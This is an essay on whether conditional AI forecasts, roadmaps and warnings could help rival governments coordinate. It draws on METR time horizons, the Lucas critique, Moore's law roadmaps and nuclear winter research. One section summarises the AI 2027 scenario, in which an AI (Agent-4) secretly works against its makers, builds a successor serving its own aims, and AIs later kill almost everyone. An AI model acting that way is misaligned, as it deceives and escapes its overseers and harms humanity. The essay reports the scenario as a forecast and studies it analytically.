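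| Horizon at the start | Time to 160 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months | Time to 160 hours if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 months | 26 months |
| 27 hours | 9 months | 18 months |
| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |

People often extrapolate trends in AI time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when these horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, projected that AI would be able to complete one-month tasks by the end of 2027. It jokingly described this as extrapolating "irresponsibly".

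The columns of the table look like the rows of the IPCC's, but an emissions scenario describes what people do, whereas a doubling time reflects both what people do and how the technology responds. Horizons grew as fast as they did partly because companies kept buying more chips. Two governments that agreed on a doubling time of 3.6 months would therefore also be agreeing, perhaps without noticing, that investment would continue.

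Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to separate the two. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also produces better algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments. In simplified form, let *g* stand for a steady growth rate:

*g*<sub>horizon</sub> = *a* × *g*<sub>compute</sub> + *b* × *g*<sub>algorithms</sub>

If *g*<sub>algorithms</sub> is a fixed multiple of *g*<sub>compute</sub>, then so is *g*<sub>horizon</sub>. Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore double the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the wait for 160-hour tasks would rise from about 9 months to about 18.

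The effect of a policy depends heavily on whether this model is right. If companies kept their hardware spending flat, the annual growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give imply that computing power would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, from better hardware alone, instead of 3.75. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, 160-hour tasks would be about 30 months away. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, and horizons tracked effective compute, the wait would be about 15 months. These figures are rough because they combine averages over about a decade with a recently measured doubling time. But they show a specific technical disagreement about how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power, which would have stayed hidden if each side had published only a date. Experts from both countries could investigate it together.

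### What a six-week delay would change

In one real case, the AI company Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

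The AI Futures Project reached a very different view of the pause's importance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the project's computer model, which simulates AI systems taking over more of the work of AI research. Because many of the model's quantities are uncertain, it produces a distribution of possible dates, and the project looks at how far a policy shifts that distribution. Lifland thinks the estimated delay is slightly too low.

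A six-week pause can cause a delay of only a few days because the company's staff keep running experiments and improving their methods, and the delayed model benefits from what they learn. The project estimated a larger effect for "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new model in its own AI research. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and committed Anthropic to try 14. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

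| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Lifland generously assumed that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock explain that even this would not gain more time, because researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. The two sets of estimates are similar, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model.

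Estimates like these could be more useful to rival governments than a forecast date. An official in Beijing who heard that an American company had paused for six weeks might think China had gained six weeks. If both governments accepted the model, they would conclude that the pause had changed little and that a waiting period would change more. But there are several reasons to doubt that any model of AI progress deserves the trust that climate physics has earned.

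### Measurements that are less settled than physics

Climate scientists' own central number is not very precise. The IPCC considers it very likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by between 2 and 5°C, so the top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom. METR's measurements can be much less certain, even for a model that already exists. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range whose top is more than 12 times its bottom.

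Long tasks are the main difficulty. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The newer, harder tasks METR used for its November measurements help, but they also make old forecasts hard to check. In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too low. The change in tasks makes it hard to compare the January forecast with the 27 hours METR reported in November, even though the two numbers are close.

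The steady trend may also hide changes in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption held up fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so this matters less for the step from 27 to 160 hours, but it makes the long historical trend harder to read as a law.

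*METR Time Horizons* noted that time horizons had begun growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

The inference from measured capability to real effects is weaker still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2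 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

METR has noticed the same problem. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI performance falls substantially when assessors judge work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Older forecasts of economic effects had even less evidence to draw on. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which training GPT-4 took about 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and training human-level AI would take about 10<sup>35</sup>. Training an AI able to do a fifth of all jobs would take somewhere between those two amounts, a range of eleven powers of ten.

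Supporters of conditional forecasts can reply that rivals do not need certainty, because in Fearon's model their estimates only have to be close enough for a deal. A joint forecast could give wide ranges, as the IPCC does, and could predict only measured capability, not effects on jobs or military power. Experts can also narrow the ranges with better tests. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to examine influential AI models as severely as scientists examine climate models. The supporters' reply seems right for modest questions, such as how performance on a fixed set of tasks responds to more computing power. It is less convincing for the question governments care about most, which is how much the next generation of AI would help a rival.

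### AI that speeds up AI research

In the simplest conditional forecast, people choose the inputs, and these determine AI capability. But AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, so capability is also an input. Genewein and colleagues explain why this could matter a great deal. A quantity *x* that grows at a constant percentage rate grows exponentially. If the percentage rate instead rises in proportion to *x*, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*<sup>2</sup>, and *x* becomes infinite at time 1/(*kx*<sub>0</sub>), where *x*<sub>0</sub> is its starting value. In reality, bottlenecks would slow the growth before then, but nobody knows when they would take effect, and small errors in *k* would soon produce very different forecasts.

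Whitfill and colleagues rule out a takeoff driven by software alone, while the AI Futures Project's model allows for one. Two governments could agree on every input and still get very different answers if they used different models.

Recent evidence has already surprised the AI Futures Project. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive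 forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure. The median date for AI that fully automates AI research became February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All of these forecasts are loosely conditional, since they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition did not prevent the error, which was in the technical part of the model. A rival government would also find METR's evidence difficult to check, because METR says that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

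Conditional forecasting can still work when a system contains feedback. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and climate models include this effect because scientists can measure it. AI researchers have begun to measure the feedback in their own field. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, gave people eight hours to speed up a program that further trains AI models, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

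Such experiments could play the same role in AI forecasting that laboratory measurements of gases play in climate science. Their results go out of date much faster, though, because a new AI model may change the speed-up within months, while the way water vapour traps heat stays the same. A joint forecast would therefore need repeated measurements, and both sides would have to accept the tasks and models tested.

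### When a new policy breaks an old pattern

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas identified another problem. Economists of the time estimated relationships from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour in the light of existing policy, so a change in policy will change the relationships too. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government tried to exploit this by letting prices rise faster, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages. Unemployment would then return to its earlier level, with higher inflation.

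The Lucas critique applies to AI. METR measured its doubling time while companies were largely free to train whatever they could afford. If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power in training runs, companies would have a reason to move researchers to work on better algorithms. A forecast based on the old relationship between computing power and progress would overstate how much the limit slowed progress.

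A proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based partly on perplexity shows how this might happen. Perplexity is closely related to loss and is lower when a model predicts text better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but expect companies to keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limits ended, or one company broke them, progress could jump back towards its earlier path.

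Companies might also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text. An inspector would notice that trick, but subtler ones might succeed. Perplexity would then stop being a good guide to ability because governments had begun to rely on it.

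Lucas thought conditional forecasts could be useful if economists based them on things that policy doesn't change, such as technology and people's preferences, and asked how people would respond to a policy they understood. In AI, a scaling law for a fixed training method comes much closer to meeting this standard than a doubling time does, because a treaty cannot change how a given method responds to more data. Forecasters can also model evasion explicitly, and Larsen and colleagues simulate the unused progress that would build up under several proposed limits. Small trials such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period may help by showing how researchers adapt before any government relies on a longer wait.

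Forecasters could avoid part of the problem by making their forecasts conditional on inputs rather than policies. The IPCC's table is conditional on emissions, so if companies evade a carbon tax, emissions are higher but the table stays correct. An AI forecast could likewise be conditional on the computing power that developers use, whatever the law permits.

But AI has no running total, like tonnes of carbon dioxide, that captures most of what matters. Progress depends on algorithms as well as computing power, and a company can improve its algorithms in secret. Two governments might agree on what a given amount of computing power could achieve with today's methods and still disagree about how far the other side's methods had advanced.

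## The view that a forecast is useful because it changes behaviour

Experts who write conditional forecasts want them to stay accurate however people respond, while other forecasters hope to change what people do. Some publish a frightening forecast so that people will prevent the outcome it describes, in which case the forecast succeeds by turning out false. Others publish a date or a rate of progress for people to plan around, and the planning makes it come true.

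### AI 2027 as a warning

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that society was "nowhere near prepared" for superintelligence and that they hoped to start a broad conversation about steering towards a better future. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. On the scenario's website, the team call it their best guess, give their goal as "predictive accuracy" and say it is not a recommendation. Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the team also wanted to give critics something specific to disagree with, and to reach people who would finish a story but not an abstract argument.

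The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started again several times. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the decision-makers. In the resulting story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China pools its companies' research under a fictional rival, DeepCent, and steals one of OpenBrain's models. By October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company staff has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind.

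The team wrote the racing ending first. In it, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The United States and China later agree to replace their AIs with one that is supposed to serve both countries, but the AIs on both sides have goals of their own, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. The team then added a more hopeful branch from the same vote, in which OpenBrain slows down and uses its lead of a few months to switch to safer methods, which happen to work.

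AI Futures Project endorses the choice to slow down, but not everything else that people do in that branch. Lifland said the team had tried to write an ending that would go well even if a few months of safety work were not enough, but could not make the international politics realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was even more pessimistic. It called the racing ending the only realistic one and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. This pessimism could weaken a warning, because readers have a reason to change course only if they think doing so could work.

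### Whether the story makes itself more likely

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, objected soon after publication that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that a smooth story makes events seem inevitable and hides the points at which people could intervene. The authors did say that they hoped the scenario would not happen, but in a footnote. Huang compares the danger to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money that then helps it win. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario discouraging. If investors speed up and safety researchers lose heart, both reactions make the racing ending more likely.

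Kokotajlo replied to Huang online. By her account, he said the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and doubted it would have that much influence. He said policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public debate to asking a handful of powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought he underrated his influence and that the team could have waited and published the forecast and recommendations together.

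Huang seems to have been right about the influence. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, and the American vice-president later said that he had read the scenario. But a large readership does not show in which direction the scenario influenced people. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so governments did not need *AI 2027* to learn that AGI might be worth racing for. The newer idea for many readers was probably that whoever won the race might lose control of the AGI.

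The harder problem is that a reader who finds the plot of AI 2027 convincing may also be convinced by OpenBrain's executives, who argue against stopping because their rival DeepCent is close behind. An American official could finish the story determined to protect AI models from theft, which would slow the race, or determined to build the next model sooner.

AI Futures Project published the recommendations about fifteen months later in *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Semafor reports that the plan asks the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research. This answers much of Huang's complaint, although readers of the first scenario had to wait more than a year for the second.

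### Why a successful warning looks mistaken

The year-2000 computer fault shows how hard it is to judge a warning after people have acted on it. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s experts warned that computers in banks, power stations and hospitals could fail, and organisations around the world checked and repaired their software. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the work. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

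The fault caused a computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Critics took this as proof that the preparation had been wasteful. Defenders answered that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere.

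The quiet New Year could not settle the argument. Suppose one expert had put the chance of disaster without repairs at 80% and another at 5%, while both thought repairs would cut it to 1%. Once the repairs were done, both gave a quiet day a 99% chance. In Kopec's terms the likelihood ratio is one, so the quiet day is no evidence about which expert was right about the risk without repairs.

Scientists have had more success judging the warning about the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Nobody can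 observe what would have happened if governments had done nothing, so in 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated it, assuming that production had kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2065.

The simulation is persuasive because chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whether or not governments sign a treaty, and chemists can measure the reaction in a laboratory. Nobody has a similar independent way to work out what unrepaired software would have done to the world's banks. If the United States and China slowed down after reading *AI 2027*, anyone judging the scenario would likewise have to estimate what an AI that nobody built would have done, and how two governments would have behaved in a race they did not run.

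Self-fulfilling forecasts create the opposite problem. King and Mertens, who write about the ethics of prediction, point out that such forecasts "prompt no error signals", because the outcome matches the prediction even if the prediction did harm. Anyone who grades forecasters only on what happened will therefore rate those who helped cause a race above those who helped prevent one.

The AI Futures Project has already made bets that would be graded this way. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. If alarmed governments stopped AI companies from reaching it, Basch would collect the money even though the warning had worked. In another bet, Jan Kulveit will receive $100 if judges decide in 2028 that *AI 2027* was less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo had published in 2021, and will otherwise pay $800. The project complained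 that most offers came down to whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028. It asked instead for conditional bets about what would follow if it did. Nobody would lose such a bet just because the explosion had been prevented.

Judges could also look at predictions for the period before the committee's vote. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, though the blog belongs to Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. The team considered its forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones because they relied heavily on extending existing trends. Accurate forecasts for that period are some evidence of skill, but they are little evidence about whether Agent-4 would turn on its makers, which is the most important part of the warning.

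People who issue warnings also have a motive to make them too strong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this is why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. If they publicly allowed for the emissions cuts their warnings would cause, people might worry less and make smaller cuts. A rival government will know about this motive, so Chinese officials who read an American warning that everyone must slow down have to ask whether its authors believe it or merely think it will have good effects, especially if slowing down would leave China behind.

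### How Moore's law became a schedule

A forecast that people want to come true avoids some of these problems. The usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, reaching about 50. He extended the trend and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. That year he revised the rate to a doubling about every two years.

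Companies gradually began to plan around the trend. A new generation of chips needs finer lenses and light sources to print the circuits, new chemicals to coat the silicon, better wafers and new design software. Different companies supply these parts, and each part can take many years to develop. A lens maker that finishes two years before the chemicals are ready has spent heavily on a machine that nobody can use yet, and one that finishes two years late delays everyone else. The companies therefore needed a common date at least as much as an accurate prediction.

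From 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, brought its members' engineers together to write roadmaps. These took Moore's law as a baseline, as Sarma and colleagues note. Each generation of chips was to have features about 0.7 times as wide as the last. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each component would take up half the area and twice as many would fit. The engineers then worked backwards, listing what every technology had to achieve each year to keep to that schedule. In later editions they coloured a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to meet it, so researchers and funders could see where the schedule was most likely to fail.

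American chip makers began cooperating in the 1980s largely because they feared Japanese competition. But by the end of the 1990s, the association had invited Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe to take part, and the document had become the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. Commercial rivals from competing countries were now jointly forecasting their own progress.

In 1996, Moore called the prediction "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues), because every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace. That fear also made the schedule unstable. The 1994 edition expected features 0.18 micrometres wide in 2001, but leading companies were selling such chips in 1999. Each company knew its competitors' target date and had a reason to reach the target sooner. The engineers then brought later dates forward,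 which gave the companies a new schedule to beat.

Shared belief could not overcome physical limits and rising costs indefinitely. In the mid-2000s chips became too hot for designers to keep raising their speed as they shrank the components. Factories grew so expensive that the number of companies making the most advanced processors fell from about twenty in 2001 to four by 2016. Those four could deal directly with their suppliers and had less use for an industry-wide plan. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016 and predicted that transistors might stop shrinking within about five years. Engineers at the IEEE, a professional association, started a successor that focused more on the needs of different kinds of computer and less on a single rate of shrinkage.

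### Numbers that people expect each other to use

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can coordinate on an answer that has no special merit. He asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two had no prior arrangement and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than eleven o'clock, but each person chose it because the other would probably choose it too. Economists now call such an answer a focal point.

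A roadmap's date can work the same way. Suppose a chip maker and an equipment maker must each plan for a new generation of chips every two years or every three. Both prefer the faster pace, but neither gains anything if their plans differ.

| | Equipment maker plans for two years | Equipment maker plans for three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip maker plans for two years** | Each gains 10 | Each gains 0 |
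| **Chip maker plans for three years** | Each gains 0 | Each gains 8 |

Let *q* be the chance, in the chip maker's view, that the equipment maker will plan for three years. Planning for two years is worth 10(1 − *q*) to the chip maker, and planning for three is worth 8*q*, so three years is the better choice if *q* is above 5/9, or about 56%. A published roadmap with a three-year cycle could easily make each company that confident about the other. Both would follow it, and the roadmap would be right, even though both would have been better off with two years. A two-year roadmap would also have been right. Research into what the companies were going to do anyway could not have identified one of these numbers as the true forecast. A roadmap with a new generation every three months would still have failed, because the engineers could not have delivered it.

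The title of *AI 2027* shows how a date can become prominent even when it isn't the forecasters' best estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication and that other members of the team had later dates. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

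The most likely year can come well before the median because of possible interruptions. In its follow-up post, the project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story that includes only likely events will leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. Few people who see the title will do this calculation, and Lifland said that readers had fixed on the year more than the team expected. A government that planned around 2027 because everyone else was talking about it would have adopted a faster schedule than the forecasters believed in.

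### Whether rivals would want the same date

Sarma and colleagues think that shared AI timelines could help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation, much as the roadmap helped chip makers. This is plausible where everyone gains from being ready at the same time. For example, two governments might want their inspectors to have tests for dangerous abilities before a certain kind of AI arrives. If they agreed on an expected date, both would know when to start work, even if the date was off by a year or two.

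A forecast date for the AI itself is different because rivals may try to beat it. A lens maker gains nothing from finishing before the rest of the industry, but a government that expects its rival to reach a milestone in 2030 may want to reach it in 2029. Chip makers felt some of the same temptation, as the early arrival of the 0.18-micrometre chips shows. But a chip maker that lost the race could stop manufacturing and stay in business. AMD, one of Intel's main competitors, spun off its factories in 2009 and has since paid other companies to make its chips. A state that feared for its security could hardly drop out and buy its military power from the winner.

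Schelling thought that focal points could work even between enemies, who can settle on a conspicuous line if each prefers a limit to none. He noted that the opposing sides in the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas against each other's troops. Both could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, he argued, whereas "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much and where. *AI 2040* can be read as an attempt to supply such a line, since 2040 is a round and memorable date for two governments to hold to. But Germany and Britain could each see whether the other had used gas, and a memorable date would not make rivals in an AI race prefer a limit or help them tell whether the other side was keeping it.

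The roadmap has a better claim than the warning to have anchored expectations. Companies believed it and knew that their competitors and suppliers had helped to write it. When they acted on it, it usually stayed sound enough to plan by, provided that engineers revised it every year or two. A warning like *AI 2027* can make two governments afraid of the same outcome, which may be valuable, but its dates will be wrong if they respond as intended. Its claim that racing would end badly could still hold, because that is a conditional forecast. The roadmap's success is also harder to repeat than it looks, because its dates held only while companies wanted to arrive together, and moved earlier whenever one of them saw an advantage in arriving first.

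## The view that nuclear winter and climate findings are weaker precedents than supposed

The hope that a joint AI forecast could steady two rivals draws on a simple account of the 1980s that critics doubt. In that account, scientists worked out that a nuclear war would freeze much of the planet, the United States and the Soviet Union both believed them, and the two countries began to disarm. Critics object that the scientists had to guess at much human behaviour to reach their results, and that it is hard to name a single weapon either government gave up because of those results.

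### From warheads to hunger

The US Congress asked for a new review of the subject in its defence legislation for 2021, and an expert committee of the National Academies wrote it, publishing *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee's instructions left out radioactive fallout. The committee divided the rest of the path from explosion to harm into six stages.

| Stage | What researchers need to know | Where people's choices enter |
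|---|---|---|
| Use of weapons | How many warheads explode, where and in what season | Leaders decide whether and what to attack |
| Fire | How much of a city burns and how much soot it gives off | Builders have chosen the materials, and firefighters may or may not be able to work |
| Smoke | Whether the soot rises above the rain clouds | Hardly at all |
| Climate | How far sunlight, temperature and rainfall drop | Hardly at all |
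| Ecosystems | How plants and animals cope with sudden cold | People may clear forests to replace lost farmland |
| Society | How many people go hungry or fall ill | Governments, traders and households react, for example by hoarding |

The smoke stage matters so much because soot in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out in rain fairly quickly, while soot in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can block sunlight for years.

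The committee gave researchers four scenarios to model: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, one of 400 warheads, one of 150 warheads between regional powers, and a single explosion. It assumed that each country would fire half its stockpile and keep the rest in reserve, while some earlier researchers had assumed that it would fire everything. The committee also warned that the real number of explosions could be considerably higher or lower "depending on each adversary's choice".

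Researchers can get round this problem by treating each war as a scenario, as climate scientists treat emissions, but only at the first of the six stages. In the last two, people make their choices after the war has begun, so researchers have to predict them. Famine in a country that no bomb had touched would depend partly on whether grain exporters kept selling, which can't be calculated from the physics of soot. The National Academies committee thought scientists could simulate the climate itself fairly well, but called it a paradox that governments most need guidance on the human parts of the chain, where researchers know least.

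Uncertainty also accumulates from each stage to the next, as the committee found. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the final harm is the product of six numbers, one for each stage, and that researchers know each number to within a factor of 2. If all six errors are in the same direction, the answer could be off by a factor of up to 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the comparable factor is 2<sup>√6</sup>, or about 5.5. The real chain is not a simple product, since extra smoke makes little difference once most of the sunlight is blocked.

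The committee ran no models of its own and did not say how much cooling any of its four war scenarios would cause. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done. A government can find individual studies of how 400 warheads would affect its harvest, but no agreed table like the one the IPCC provides for emissions.

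### The 1983 study and its revisions

The study that made nuclear winter famous, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, appeared in *Science* in December 1983. It grew out of research on Martian dust storms, which heat the upper air and cool the ground below. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010, summarizes the work.

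In the study's main case, 10,400 weapons exploded with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it on cities and industry. The explosions and fires put 225 million tons of smoke into the air. For more than a week, less than 5% of normal sunlight reached the ground in the northern middle latitudes. Temperatures fell by up to 30°C within a few weeks and stayed below freezing for about three months.

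The model had only one dimension, height. It calculated temperatures above a single point that stood for the whole planet, so it could not account for the oceans warming the land. By the end of 1984, Western scientists had tried two- and three-dimensional models that included the oceans' effect, and these gave temperature drops of around 10°C.

The choice of targets also made a large difference. The scientists found considerable cooling even when they modelled a 100-megaton attack on cities, and less severe effects when they modelled a 3,000-megaton attack on military sites that avoided cities. Part of this contrast came from different assumptions about smoke. The CIA thought that the quantity of smoke from a given war could vary by a factor of ten or more. Reasonable assumptions about the particles gave the clouds an optical depth, τ, of anything from 0.02 to 3. A cloud lets through a fraction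 *e*<sup>−τ</sup> of direct sunlight, which here means anything from 98% down to 5%.

The historian Andrew Ross recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that larger studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions but still pointed to catastrophic cooling after a full war between the superpowers. Atmospheric scientists returned to the subject in 2007 and found that a war between India and Pakistan could cause harmful global cooling, and that one between the United States and Russia, even with their smaller modern arsenals, could cool the world as much as the last ice age did.

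Revisions like these are normal in a young field, but they were awkward for anyone who wanted governments to act at once, because an official who doubted the 1983 figures in 1984 turned out to be partly right.

### What Soviet scientists said in private

The CIA wanted to know whether Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter. It was fairly sure they had heard of it. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the research in the Soviet Union, said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and a former chief of the general staff.

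The Soviet research itself did not impress the agency. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov had adapted an American climate model to a Soviet computer, which needed 40 hours for a calculation that an American Cray-1 could do in about eight minutes. They assumed the equivalent of 700 million tons of smoke, three times as much as in the main American case. They also had the smoke and dust absorb all the sunlight, when 50 to 70% would have been more reasonable. In their model, the United States cooled by about 40°C.

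Soviet scientists publicly called the effects certain. Aleksandrov told a Soviet news agency that a nuclear war of any size would mean "the disappearance of the human race" or its decline to below a prehistoric level. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists privately admitted to errors and said that substantial uncertainties remained. Soviet hosts sometimes drafted a conference's final report before the foreign scientists arrived.

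Moscow showed no interest in running the Soviet and American models on the same data, and senior officials seem to have vetoed joint experiments. According to the agency, this was because the Soviet government wanted Western voters to press for cuts in American weapons, and joint research might find a milder winter than Soviet scientists had announced. If so, public agreement on the finding made the two countries less likely to study it together, because Soviet scientists had already announced a result.

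The assessment's first key judgment was that Soviet nuclear policy would not change "solely as a result of Nuclear Winter research". The analysts' reasons were that the evidence was not yet convincing and, "more important", that Soviet leaders saw no sign that the Americans were changing their weapons programmes in response.

The second reason bears on whether a shared finding can anchor expectations. The CIA's analysts assumed that leaders in Moscow and Washington had essentially the same scientific information. They thought Soviet leaders probably expected cold and darkness in some regions but not the end of life on Earth. The two sides' beliefs may therefore have been close, but each judged the other's more by its spending than by what its scientists said. Soviet leaders watched American missile programmes. The analysts suggested watching Soviet food stores, because a large increase might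 be an early sign that Moscow was preparing for a year without harvests. By December 1984 the Soviets had seen no change in American plans, and the analysts had noticed no significant interest from the Soviet military.

The assessment is one rival's opinion of the other, and the analysts admitted they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought. They also noted that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original and useful. The word "solely" means that nuclear winter could still have been one influence among several. The analysts finished the assessment three months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

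### Hawks and doves

Americans who took nuclear winter seriously disagreed about what to do. Rueter and Kalil (1991) reviewed the debate in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* and found that both hawks and doves had responded "in an ideological manner". Hawks used the research to argue for limited nuclear strikes, less environmentally damaging weapons and missile defences. Doves used it to argue for deterrence through mutual destruction, for arms control or for complete disarmament. Rueter and Kalil had more respect for a third group, the "pragmatic Center", whose members they thought more flexible.

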